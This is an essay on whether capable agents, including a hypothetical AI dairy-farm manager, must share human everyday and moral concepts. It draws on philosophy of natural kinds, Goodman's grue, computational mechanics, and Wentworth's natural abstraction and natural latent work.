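# Must an Agent's Concepts Match Human Moral and Everyday Categories?

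## World models, concepts and morally salient categories

An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a rat in a maze or a self-driving car. To act well, it has to predict what will happen, which requires treating some situations as alike. People distinguish cows from horses, sickness from health, and gifts from thefts, and some of these distinctions matter morally. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether a capable agent built very differently from a human would have to make the same distinctions. The answer bears on whether people could give such an agent an instruction about suffering or theft and have the agent understand it as they intended.

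Suppose an agent manages a dairy farm, and its goal is to earn as much as possible from milk. It receives video from the barn, temperatures from collars on the cows, milk weights, feed prices and the farmer's messages. It opens gates, mixes feed, orders medicines and writes reports. People disagree about whether this agent must have the concept of pain, and much of the disagreement comes from reading "must" and "have" differently.

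### Models, variables and control

An agent's *world model* is the part of it that represents how the world is and how it will change, including under the agent's own actions. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, writes the dynamics the model must learn as p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the present state s and an action a. Some researchers reserve the term for an explicit simulator that the agent can run forward, while others, as Oh notes, apply it to any internal structure that captures predictive regularities. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines it as a compressed model of how physical states change, under finite computing resources. Compression matters for categories because an agent with unlimited memory and computing time would have little reason to group things at all.

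The categories and variables that make up a world model are its *ontology*. Some of them match nothing a sensor reports. For example, no instrument in the barn measures infection directly. The agent detects a warm udder, a drop in milk and a cow standing apart from the herd, and one hidden quantity, infection, would explain all three. Statisticians call a hidden quantity like this a *latent variable*. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) treats latent-variable models as the natural framework for studying what a network has learned about the process behind its data.

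*Prediction* means forecasting what will happen. *Control* here means acting to bring about chosen outcomes in the environment, not human supervision of AI systems, which is often called control too. Information that helps with prediction may not help with control. In notation that Oh takes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, P(y | x) is the probability of y on seeing x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y on making x happen. A cow that stands apart from the herd may be infected and will probably give less milk tomorrow, but leading a healthy cow away from the herd does not infect her.

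Engineers have built machines that separate modelling the world from pursuing a goal. In Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), a large network first learned to model the environment, and a small controller then learned to perform a task with the large network's help. Oh points out that a model learned this way can serve many goals. So a category may enter an agent's world model for reasons unrelated to the agent's goals.

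### Everyday categories and moral ones

Everyday categories are the ones ordinary people use to sort and talk about things. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) requires only that at least one person uses a human concept and can communicate effectively about it. Human concepts change over time, so an agent whose concepts match ours now may not match those people use later. Nobody had the concept *smartphone* a century ago, and the hunters of 100,000 years ago probably had distinctions that nobody now understands.

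A *morally salient category* is one people use to pick out what matters morally in a situation, such as person, suffering, consent or cruelty. The word "salience" comes from the philosopher Barbara Herman, who described "rules of moral salience" in "The Practice of Moral Judgment" (1985). Her rules fill a gap in Kant's ethics. Kant tests a plan by asking whether everyone could act on it, but the test only works on a plan that somebody has already described, and one act has many descriptions. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, retells Elizabeth Anscombe's case of a man who poisons a group of Nazis through their water supply. He is moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the inhabitants, and the physical facts don't settle which description to test. On Herman's account, people first need to discern "the moral marks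 of their actions and circumstances". The rules that guide them are not themselves moral rules. People learn them through upbringing, so a different culture could teach different ones. An agent without an upbringing would have to acquire them in some other way, if it could acquire them at all.

A morally salient feature can be a nonmoral fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) gives the example of someone having an infection, which is both perceptible and morally relevant. Other salient categories include a judgment, as when calling someone callous or brave both describes and judges them. Philosophers call such concepts *thick*, in contrast to *thin* concepts like good and ought, which mainly express judgments.

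An agent that manages a dairy farm with milk revenue as its only goal may not need all of these categories. A sensor measures *temperature* directly, and milk spoils if nobody monitors it. The farmer thinks in terms of the individual *cow*, but the agent could conceivably track udders or treat the herd as one large animal. *Infection* is hidden, but it matters to the agent because it spreads and costs money. *Pain* is also hidden, and although a cow in pain may eat less and give less milk, the agent might need only variables for gait and appetite. A farmhand who kicks a cow for fun is guilty of *cruelty*, but it is unclear whether that category groups anything useful for this agent. Two heifers can be physically alike even if one is *stolen*, because that depends on who owned her and how she came to the farm. *Easy to understand* is not a moral category, but whether it applies to the agent's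 weekly report depends on the farmer's mind, so the agent couldn't determine it by inspecting the barn.

### Four ways to have a concept

In the weakest sense, an agent has the concept of pain if the information is *present*, meaning that some internal state varies with whether, say, a cow is in pain, and a clever enough outsider could recover the answer from that state. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science, treats this as the least restrictive notion of representation. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The signals leaving the retina also carry the identity of the object in view, though extracting it takes a lot of further processing.

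A stronger sense requires a *distinct variable*, one that rises and falls with pain and that a simple readout can find. An agent with such a variable *tracks* the category, whether or not the variable does anything. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, make this precise. Let w be the actual state of the world, α the sensors, and f₁ the first part of a network's computation. The network contains a model of some feature φ(w) if there is a simple function g such that

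g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

In their example, w is a living room, α is the camera of a robot vacuum cleaner, and φ(w) is the robot's state on a floor plan. On the farm, φ(w) could be 1 when a given cow is in pain and 0 when she is not. If g could be any function, the definition would be empty, because g could compute φ(w) itself. Li and colleagues therefore restrict g to a class of simple functions, often linear ones, and in practice they accept a good approximation instead of strict equality. Where the world is too messy to describe mathematically, they suggest restricting φ to features a person could describe. A search restricted in this way will find only human categories, if it finds anything, and would miss a variable for something no human has ever named.

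A variable can track a category cleanly and still have no effect on what an agent concludes or does. The agent *reasons with* the category only if the variable has such an effect, and the direct way to test this is to change the variable and observe the result. Li and colleagues recount how a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews developed a single neuron that tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when experimenters held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. Freiesleben includes the same test in his definition of representation, under which a part of a model represents a concept only if removing or altering that part changes the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) credits Harding with a similar pair of criteria, one for carrying information about a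 property and another for using that information.

Finally, an agent may *care* about the category, meaning that its goals refer to it. For example, it may choose the outcome with less pain when two outcomes are otherwise the same. An agent can reason about pain without having this preference, as a torturer does when he uses the same concept of pain as a vet but doesn't try to reduce it. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a 2024 essay, expects AI systems that predict people to contain fairly explicit representations of human values, but sees little reason to think those representations would shape the systems' own values in a way people would like.

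However, what an agent can care about depends on what its world model represents. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a machine that maximises paperclips, whose world model must include paperclips if its goal is to refer to them. An agent with no variable for pain could at best care about something that happens to correlate with pain.

### A machine that thinks in quantum fields

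John Wentworth, the essay's author, works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He has used a toy case in which an AI has information about human concepts but doesn't think with them. The AI models the whole world directly as quantum fields, the basic entities of particle physics. Its model contains quantum-level simulations of people, and so in a sense contains their concepts, but the AI doesn't use those concepts in its own thinking. If it were put in charge of the farm, it would predict every cow's flinches and every word of the farmer's complaints without having a variable for cow, flinch or complaint. Anyone who wanted to give it a goal about cows would have to specify that goal in terms of quantum fields.

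One objection is that a machine this capable could work out human concepts whenever it needed them, much as a physicist who knows relativity can still do school mechanics. Wentworth replies that it might never need them. To answer the farmer, it could simulate what follows from each sound its loudspeaker might make, then emit the sound that leads to the outcome it is after. Even if it performed as well as a machine that thinks in terms of cows, the difference would matter, because its performance is measured against its own goal, which is defined in terms of physical fields. Its idea of a healthy herd could match the farmer's in every case so far and differ in the next.

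Wentworth does not expect a powerful AI to work like this, and the computation would be intractable. The case is still useful as an example of how a model could in principle contain every fact about a cow's pain without having a variable for pain.

### What "must" can mean

Someone who says that a capable agent must have the concept of pain may mean that the concept is *logically required*, so that no possible agent could be capable without it. A single coherent counterexample defeats that claim, however impractical it is. The quantum machine is such a counterexample to the claim that variables and reasoning are logically required. Li and colleagues give a simpler example, a program that perfectly predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. It would be unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game.

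Presence is different. Write P for whether the cow is in pain, Z for the agent's internal state and Y for its forecasts. The agent computes Y from Z, and processing can preserve information or lose it but cannot add any, so

I(Z; P) ≥ I(Y; P),

where I(A; B) measures how much A reveals about B. If the forecasts carry information about pain, the internal state carries at least as much. This much is a matter of logic, and the lookup table satisfies the analogous condition for the game.

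On a second reading, *selection for competence favours* the concept. Evolution, training and commercial competition all weed out poor performers, and a good set of categories is a large advantage when memory and time are short. This "must" allows exceptions and depends on the task. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the texture of a maze's walls doesn't matter to a rat looking for food along the corridors, but it matters a good deal once the rat looks for a place to climb out. Similarly, an owner who keeps whichever farm manager earns most from milk puts pressure on the manager to track infection, but to track cruelty only so far as cruelty affects the milk.

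The claim may instead be that agents *usually turn out* to have the concept, which is a matter of observation. Freiesleben reviewed the evidence on neural networks and judged it likely that they learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. Such findings depend on what the systems learned from. Learning the categories of English helps a network predict English captions, but it would not help a farm-management system that learned only from collars and milk meters.

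Combining four senses of "have" with three of "must" gives twelve claims, and no argument in this debate supports all of them. A theorem about information can establish that every good forecaster contains information about pain, yet leave open whether any variable corresponds to it. An argument from competence might give the farm manager a reason to use the concept of pain in its reasoning, but no reason to care about pain. If researchers find a variable for cruelty in one language model, they have shown that such variables occur, but not that an agent needs one.

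### Natural abstractions or alien concepts

The best-known case for expecting agreement is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the claim that many kinds of mind, learning from the same world, will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides it into three parts: that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself; that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought; and that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same ones. AISafety.info, an introductory site, gives the example of a wheel. Describing it atom by atom would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but a handful are enough to describe how it interacts with other things. Wentworth regards the first two parts as empirical and hopes for theorems about the third.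 Later work on the third part centres on a formal object called a *natural latent*.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is mostly about variables and reasoning, and the necessity it claims comes mostly from selection. It allows for gaps in an agent's concepts. In the discussion under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth grants that a tribe on an equatorial island may never form the concept of snow. The hypothesis also doesn't imply that an agent will care about the things it has concepts for. Wentworth has been more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values themselves are.

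Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, takes nearly the opposite view. In a passage that Wentworth quotes, he writes that "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use", though he expects less divergence over electrons than over concepts that involve an agent's own workings. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons why an AI's concepts might diverge from human ones. First, there may be many ways to divide the world into concepts, and people's choice among them may reflect their own needs and brains. Second, some abstractions may be more useful than the human ones, and a system built for a hard scientific task would find them. Third, the truth about the world may be strange, so that better models move further from common sense. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right at about 10 to 20 percent.

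Both views could be true of the same agent, Wentworth's for concepts such as *temperature* and *cow*, and Yudkowsky's for concepts such as *cruelty* and *easy to understand*.

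## What makes a category natural

We need a test of naturalness to say that *temperature* is a natural category and *cruelty* perhaps isn't. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly in debates about *natural kinds*, the groupings that supposedly exist in the world itself and not just in how we talk about it. *Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* (2019) lists accounts based on essences, causal mechanisms, properties that occur together, or whichever groupings best support our predictions and explanations.

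Four examples show how the tests can give different results. Every *electron* has exactly the same mass and charge. *Trees* look alike but don't form a single evolutionary group, since an oak is more closely related to a daisy than to a pine. A *weed* is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it. A *cruel act* may be a kick, a joke or a refusal to answer a letter.

### Grue and the sense of similarity

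The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that past evidence alone can't determine which categories to generalise with. Something is *grue* if someone first examines it before a future date t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. From the same evidence, a person who generalises with "green" expects emeralds dug up after t to be green, while a person who generalises with "grue" expects them to be blue.

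We can't reject grue just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a colour's definition needs a date depends on which colour words we start with. A community that grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if first examined before t, and otherwise green) would have to define our word "green" as "grue if first examined before t, and otherwise bleen".

Goodman thought that instances support lawlike generalisations, such as that all emeralds are green, and don't support accidental ones. The philosopher Sober argues that a probabilistic treatment shows both claims to be wrong. Bayes's theorem locates the difference elsewhere. Write E for the evidence that every emerald examined so far is green. Both hypotheses predict E with certainty, so

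P(all green | E) / P(all grue | E) = P(all green) / P(all grue).

Each new green emerald makes both hypotheses more likely by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. An agent that favours the green hypothesis must therefore have favoured it before it saw any emeralds.

Goodman's own test was *entrenchment*. He held that "green" is the better category because people have used it in far more predictions. That is a fact about the history of human language, so it gives no guidance about an agent that has never used human language. Entrenchment also seems to be the wrong measure of naturalness, since the word "electron" dates only from the 1890s, yet few people would say it picks out a less natural category than "weed" does.

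W. V. Quine traced the starting preference to biology. In "Natural Kinds" (1969), he held that a standard of similarity "is in some sense innate" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*). A child who burns a hand on one stove learns from it only if the next stove already seems more like the first than a chair does. On this view, we prefer green to grue because two green stones look more alike to us than a green one and a blue one. In a passage that *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reprints, Quine credits natural selection with fitting our sense of similarity to nature well enough for simple predictions.

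Natural selection can't fully explain why we sort things by green rather than grue (green if first examined before 2100, and blue otherwise). Ancestors who sorted by grue would have behaved exactly as ours did and left just as many descendants. Innate standards of similarity also differ between species, and an AI farm manager that perceives the barn through collars and milk meters has none of ours.

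Quine considered our innate sense of similarity provisional. "Color is king in our innate quality space", he wrote, but he thought it had no special standing in the universe at large. Khalidi (2013) recounts in *Naturalizing Kinds* that Quine expected each mature science to replace felt similarity with its own precise relation. Chemists would compare molecules, biologists would compare ancestry or genes, and eventually nobody would need the notion of a kind. Khalidi replies that even if this happens, groups that share molecules or genes will still support predictions and explanations, which is all he asks of a natural kind.

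### Joints in nature

David Lewis held that a category's naturalness depends on the world rather than on the animal doing the classifying. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he counts any class of actual or possible things as a property, however miscellaneous the class. Two identical coins share infinitely many properties, but so do a coin and a donkey, so sharing properties can't by itself explain why the coins are alike. Lewis therefore supposes that a small minority of properties are *natural*, and that these properties make the things that share them resemble one another and give things their causal powers.

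The idea owes a good deal to David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher whose theory admits only a sparse set of universals (features wholly present in each thing that has them), roughly the fewest needed to describe the world completely. Lewis lists candidates that such a theory would reject, including grue, *metallic* and *owned by Fred*. But he thinks naturalness comes in degrees, and he counts *metallic* as imperfectly natural because it corresponds to a close-knit family of universals.

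This is a problem for some morally salient categories. If *owned by Fred* is excluded, *stolen from Fred* presumably is too. Lewis also says that what all who suffer pain have in common is being in some state that plays the role of pain, though probably not the same state in every case. He finds a universal for this shared feature as unacceptable as a universal for grue. An agent that used only perfectly natural properties would resemble Wentworth's quantum-field machine.

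If naturalness comes in degrees, *pain* and *tree* might still count as fairly natural categories, but it is hard to say what determines the degree. On one common reading, a property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of fundamental physics. *Having a mass above 7.31 kilograms* then counts as far more natural than *tree*, although almost nobody has a use for it. Lewis is willing to treat naturalness as a basic, unanalyzed fact, in which case an agent could find out which categories are natural only by finding out which ones work. The ranking may also be unnecessary, since *No Work For a Theory of Universals* rebuilds Lewis's accounts of causation, reference and several other notions without perfectly natural properties. If it succeeds, there is much less reason to believe in such properties.

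Richard Boyd's test suits middle-sized things better. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, describes *homeostatic property clusters*, groups of properties that often occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Both the properties and the mechanism are part of the kind's definition. Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, gives the example of mallards, which typically look, walk and quack like ducks. A one-legged mallard that doesn't walk like a duck, or a mute one that doesn't quack, is still a mallard because it comes from the same breeding population and history as the rest. Boyd expects kinds like this to have fuzzy boundaries. New species arise from populations halfway between the old species and the new, and a definition with sharp boundaries would hide how evolution works.

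Boyd's general rule is that a category must fit the causal structure of the world to the extent that people use it to predict and explain. *Gene* must fit almost completely, and *fish fork* hardly at all. *Legally married in New York State* falls in between. Who counts as properly ordained clergy is largely a matter of convention, but the law also requires consent, which Boyd regards as a psychological notion that helps explain behavior. So at least one morally salient category, consent, meets his test, and he has also applied his cluster account to moral goodness.

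Requiring an underlying process to hold a kind's properties together would exclude electrons. Magnus points out that an electron has its basic properties without any such process, and hardly anyone would conclude that electrons aren't a natural kind. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) object more broadly that property clusters don't match the kinds scientists use. Many biologists, for example, classify by ancestry even when it conflicts with likeness. Magnus answers that one mechanism can produce systematic differences as well as likenesses, as it does between male and female anglerfish.

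Trees are a hard case for a different reason. All mallards belong to one lineage, but tall woody plants evolved separately in many lineages as plants competed for light. Magnus distinguishes clusters that depend on a single shared process from clusters that depend on many similar ones, and admits he has no full account of clusters with many separate causes.

### Cross-cutting classifications

A botanist counts cabbages and Brussels sprouts as one species, *Brassica oleracea*, while a cook treats them as different vegetables. The philosopher of biology John Dupré holds that both are right. According to his *promiscuous realism*, organisms can be grouped by many relations of sameness, each of which matters to some human concern and none of which has priority. The divisions are still real. Gardeners pay attention to whether a plant survives the British winter because it matters to them, but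 whether it survives is a fact about the plant.

Critics think this makes it too easy for a category to count as natural. Stephen Mumford, whom Magnus quotes, calls Dupré "so promiscuous about natural kinds as to practically deny them". Khalidi makes a similar objection using *aquarium fish*, a category that includes lionfish and leaves out cod. He argues that it reflects what people like to look at, that there is nothing further to discover about its members, and that only categories introduced to help us find things out are candidates for natural kinds. His argument would presumably rule out *weed* too. But Khalidi seems to dismiss *aquarium fish* too quickly. Aquarium fish have to tolerate captivity, and few are very large, so knowing that a fish belongs to the category lets someone predict something about it.

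Magnus keeps much of Dupré's variety of categories but adds a requirement. A category is natural for a field of inquiry if people need it to succeed in that field. The contents of people's pockets have no natural kinds, since no way of sorting keys and lint will predict much. Baking may have natural kinds. The television cook Alton Brown made bad cheesecake until he realised that it was a custard pie. He came to sort baked goods by mixing method, because that determines where the bubbles come from. Magnus is unsure whether another scheme would serve bakers equally well, in which case Brown's categories would be useful but not natural.

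### Regions in a space of qualities

The Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors offered a geometrical test in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). Things have positions along quality dimensions such as weight, pitch, temperature and brightness. Some dimensions come bundled. Nothing can have a hue without also having a brightness, so hue, saturation and brightness together make up the domain of colour. A natural property is a *convex* region of a domain, which means that whenever x and y are in the region, so is every point between them:

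λx + (1 − λ)y, for every λ from 0 to 1.

A category is convex if everything between any two of its members also belongs to it. Red is convex, for instance, because every shade between two red shades is red. Convexity makes learning easier. An agent can remember one typical case for each category and assign each new thing to the category whose typical case is nearest. If nearness is measured by ordinary straight-line distance, the resulting categories are always convex. Grue isn't convex. On a plane with colour along one axis and the date of first examination along the other, a green emerald examined just before t and a blue one examined just after it are both grue, but a blue-green one halfway between them isn't.

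But convexity depends on the axes. Gärdenfors takes his axes from human experience, in which hue forms a circle, although wavelength is linear. An agent that somehow sensed grueness directly could have an axis on which grue is convex and green is not.

Axes also change with learning. Small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, and only later represent the two separately. When a new axis is added, a category's old region doesn't determine how far it extends along that axis. A plot of land used to be defined as an area on a map, but after the invention of the aeroplane, courts had to decide how far up it extended.

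### Where the tests disagree

| Test | Electron | Tree | Weed | Cruel act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched in past predictions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Similar by people's innate standards | No | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| Objectively natural | Highly | Slightly | Barely | Barely |
| Properties kept together by a mechanism | No | Yes, but many separate causes | Partly | Disputed |
| Real division that matters to some concern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
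| Convex region | Yes, in mass, charge and spin | Yes, in height and shape | Not in appearance | Not in bodily movement |

*Weed* gets a "partly" for mechanism because plants that colonise disturbed ground tend to grow fast and produce many seeds, but an oak seedling in a lawn is also a weed and does neither.

Entrenchment and Dupré's pluralism count nearly every category as natural, so they don't help predict which concepts a stranger would share. The innate and mechanical tests both exclude the electron, the least controversial kind of the four. Convexity gives the results most people would expect, but only because the axes changed from one column to the next. *Weed* becomes convex if we add an axis for how much the gardener wants a plant, and *cruel act* might too if we add axes for the harm an act does and the attitude of the person who does it.

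### Strange languages

Grue leads to bad predictions, at least if emeralds stay green. Eli Hirsch's *Dividing Reality* (1993) concerns ways of dividing the world that lead to no bad predictions at all. In one of his invented languages, which the review *Practically Strange* describes, no single word means green and none means circular. "Gricular" applies to whatever is green or circular, "grincular" to whatever is green or not circular, and "ngricular" to whatever is circular or not green. With G for green and C for circular,

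(G or C) and (G or not C) = G,

so a speaker who wants to report that something is green calls it both gricular and grincular. Anything an English speaker can state, this speaker can state too.

Most people feel that the language is irrational. Hirsch examined many attempts to say why and rejected every one. He concluded, with some reluctance, that strange languages are just as reasonable as English, a view called *division relativism*. Lewis's natural properties don't obviously help. Green may well be more natural than gricular, but it doesn't follow that a rational agent must have one word for green when two words convey the same fact.

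A language that replaces "green" with "gricular" (green or circular) and "grincular" (green or not circular) is less efficient for describing colour. Suppose that half of all things are green, half are circular, and neither property affects the other. Learning that something is gricular rules out a quarter of the possibilities, which is worth log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. Learning that it is also grincular adds about 0.58 bits. An English speaker conveys the whole bit with the single word "green". This gives creatures that speak slowly and remember little a good reason to avoid the language, but the reason doesn't apply to a mind with unlimited speed and memory. Even for a limited creature, "gricular" could be the more efficient word if, for example, it ate only green things and circular things and needed one word for its food.

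According to Magnus, meerkats have one alarm call for birds of prey, another for ground predators such as jackals, and a third for snakes, jackal droppings and meerkats from rival groups. Zoologists would have no other reason to group the things in the third category together, but the category makes sense for a meerkat because the right response to each is to gather round.

### Natural to an agent

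In Lewis's sense, whether a category is natural depends only on the world. Whether it is natural *to an agent* also depends on the agent's senses, memory and aims, much as whether a plant is food depends on the animal. Grass is food for a cow but not for a farmer, regardless of what either decides.

Put roughly, a category is natural to an agent if the agent would do worse without it. Let K be a set of categories. Let L(K) be the agent's average loss, measured by its own aims, when it uses K to sort what its senses deliver, and let M(K) be the memory that K takes up. The agent's best scheme is the one that minimises

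L(K) + λM(K),

where λ is the price of memory. A category is natural to the agent to the extent that the best scheme without it has a higher total. For the quantum-field machine λ is zero, finer description costs nothing, and no everyday category is natural. An agent can also be wrong about what is natural to it, as Brown was about cheesecake. The essay *Convergence of abstractions* asks when differences between people's categories are somebody's error and when they reflect different goals, and on this definition both can happen.

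In *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall proposes a more general notion, on which natural kinds are the categories that best serve not only us but a wide range of agents with other aims and capacities. *Electron* plausibly qualifies, since anyone who does chemistry or builds circuits can use it. It is less clear how wide the range should be. *Tree* probably qualifies among animals the size of a cow, which have to walk round trees and can shelter under them, but it doesn't among bacteria.

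Franklin-Hall presents the view as anti-realist, because the principle behind it is ultimately subjective. Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, similarly thinks that recent accounts that give human interests a central place fit conventionalism and not traditional realism. Brigandt, in *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about ‘natural kinds’*, would drop the label "natural kind" because it obscures those interests. Naming the agent each time we call a category natural at least keeps those interests visible.

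*Weed* is a natural category for an agent that manages pasture for cattle, because ragwort poisons cattle and thistles crowd out the grass. An agent that only measured the greenness of the field from the air would lose nothing by ignoring the category. *Cruel act* is harder to classify, because cruel acts such as a kick and an unanswered letter have little in common physically. But a biologist who wants to predict how meerkats behave has to group adders with jackal droppings, which are about as different physically, because meerkats do. An agent that wants to predict how people behave may have to group kicks with unanswered letters for the same reason.

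## Whether equally good predictors must share concepts

Meerkats and zoologists group things differently partly because they need to predict different things. It would be more surprising if two agents that predicted the same things equally well still used different concepts. Quine argued in 1975 that this is possible, because two models can make all the same testable predictions with completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, treat his point as the main obstacle to proving that different minds will share concepts.

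Suppose two farm managers record whether each cow's udder is warm and whether her milk is low. The first manager assumes that one cow in ten has a hidden infection. In this model, an infected cow has a warm udder with probability 0.9 and low milk with probability 0.8, a healthy cow has each sign with probability 0.1, and the two signs are independent within each group. The second manager has no concept of infection and simply expects warm udders in 18% of cows, and low milk in 45% of the cows with warm udders and about 11% of the others. Both managers expect 8.1% of cows to have both signs, and they agree on the other three combinations too, so no record of udders and milk could favour one model over the other. They might still disagree about the effect of cooling the udder, which is a question about control.

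In practice, people seem to share concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it could refer to before they heard it. But babies have the same kind of brain as the adults teaching them, so this is weak evidence that a software farm manager would share our concepts. A proof that unrelated agents will share concepts needs a further assumption that excludes most of the alternative models. One candidate is that the agents waste no memory.

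### The smallest perfect predictor

Imagine a cow that never kicks at two milkings in a row, and that after a calm milking has an even chance of kicking at the next. To predict whether she will kick, an agent needs to remember only her last milking. All histories that end in a kick lead to one forecast, and all that end in a calm milking lead to another.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, extend this idea to any sequence of discrete observations whose statistics stay the same over time. They put two pasts in the same group when both give the same forecast:

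P(future | past₁) = P(future | past₂), for every possible future.

They call these groups *causal states*, using "cause" in a very weak sense that requires only that one kind of event follow another with a regular probability. The complexity of a set of groups is its entropy, the average number of bits needed to record which group the process is in. The cow above has two causal states, depending on whether she kicked at her last milking. She is in the "just kicked" state a third of the time, so recording her state takes about 0.92 bits. An agent that remembered her last two milkings would have three equally common states and need 1.58 bits, without forecasting any better.

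Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no grouping of pasts predicts better than the causal states, because a causal state gives the same forecast as the complete past, and no summary of the past can be more informative than the past itself. They also show that any grouping that predicts equally well must be a subdivision of the causal states. If one of its groups mixed pasts from two causal states, the forecast for that group would be a blend of two different forecasts. A blend is more uncertain than its component forecasts are on average, so the grouping would predict worse overall. Subdividing can't reduce the memory needed, so no equally good predictor uses less memory than the causal states. Any grouping that predicts as well with as little memory must have the same groups under different names, except possibly for pasts with zero probability.

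A strong answer to Quine is that two agents that observe the same sequence, forecast it perfectly and use no more memory than they need must have the same states, whatever they are made of. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) describes an exact method for finding the smallest optimal predictor, though that predictor may have infinitely many states.

However, agents can have the same states without having the same concepts. A causal state is one label for everything relevant about the past, and the proof doesn't determine how an agent divides that label into variables. Suppose a cow has four causal states, depending on whether she is infected and whether she is hungry. One agent stores the answers to "Is she infected?" and "Is she hungry?" Another stores the answers to "Is she infected?" and "Is she infected or hungry, but not both?" Each can work out the other's answers, and under the theorem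 they are the same predictor. But the second agent has no variable for hunger, much as the speakers of Hirsch's invented language have no word for green.

The theorem also applies only to agents that predict futures of every length. If two pasts give the same forecast for the next week and different forecasts after that, an agent that only looks a week ahead can merge them and save memory. Real agents also tolerate errors. Shalizi and Crutchfield discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a good pattern greatly reduces complexity for a small loss of accuracy. Two agents that simplified in this way could drop different details, and the uniqueness proof would not cover them. The result also depends on what the agents observe. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes the causal states as the coarsest grouping that keeps all the available information about the observables, so an agent that uses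 data from collars and one that uses cameras may end up with different causal states for the same herd.

### The stolen cow and the bought cow

The same theorem gives a reason to doubt that good prediction requires moral categories. Suppose a farm has two physically similar heifers, one bought and one stolen. If nothing the agent will ever observe depends on which one was stolen, the two histories lead to the same forecast and belong to the same causal state. A minimal predictor must then drop the distinction. No one could recover from its internal state which heifer was stolen, so it wouldn't have the concept even in the weakest sense of containing the information.

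Whether a heifer was stolen matters morally even if it doesn't help predict anything, because a farm that has a stolen heifer owes something to her owner. Ownership, promises, guilt and gratitude all depend on what happened in the past, whether or not any trace of it remains. A predictor needs information about the past only when it helps predict the future. A good predictor is more likely to keep the concept *pain* than *stolen*, since a cow that is in pain now will probably move and eat differently in an hour. It has to keep at least the part of pain that affects the cow's behavior.

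One could object that two such histories never lead to exactly the same future. The stolen heifer may have a scar where someone removed an ear tag, and her owner may come looking for her. Even a one-in-a-million difference in the chance of a police visit would put the two heifers in separate causal states. This objection succeeds against the literal argument, but it gives little reason to treat *stolen* as an important category. A predictor that kept every difference that small would also have to record which bucket each heifer drank from. An agent with limited memory does best to drop the differences that affect its forecasts least.

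An agent with limited memory might track whether a heifer is *likely to be reclaimed* rather than whether it was *stolen*. These categories overlap, but a stolen heifer may not be likely to be reclaimed if nobody will ever discover the theft, and an honestly bought one may be if its receipt is missing. The agent has more reason to track theft itself if it expects people to talk about it. For example, if the farmer is going to ask next spring where each heifer came from, a stolen heifer and a bought one will lead to different conversations.

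### When one agent's concept can be translated into another's

Wentworth and Lorell study individual latent variables instead of complete summaries of the past, and they don't assume that agents economise on memory. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to a pair of observables, X₁ and X₂. These might be two distant parts of a barn, or one part at two different times. Alice explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable Λ_A, and Bob explains it with Λ_B, which may be nothing like hers. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

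They require each agent's latent to account for the whole connection between the observables. Given the latent, X₁ must carry no further information about X₂:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ).

This condition is called *mediation*. The bias of a die, for example, mediates between its rolls. While we don't know the bias, early rolls help us predict later ones, but once we know it, they no longer help.

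Alice's latent must also satisfy *redundancy*, which means that each observable is enough on its own to determine it:

Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant in this sense to the extent that any small patch of the bicycle reveals it. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are independent.

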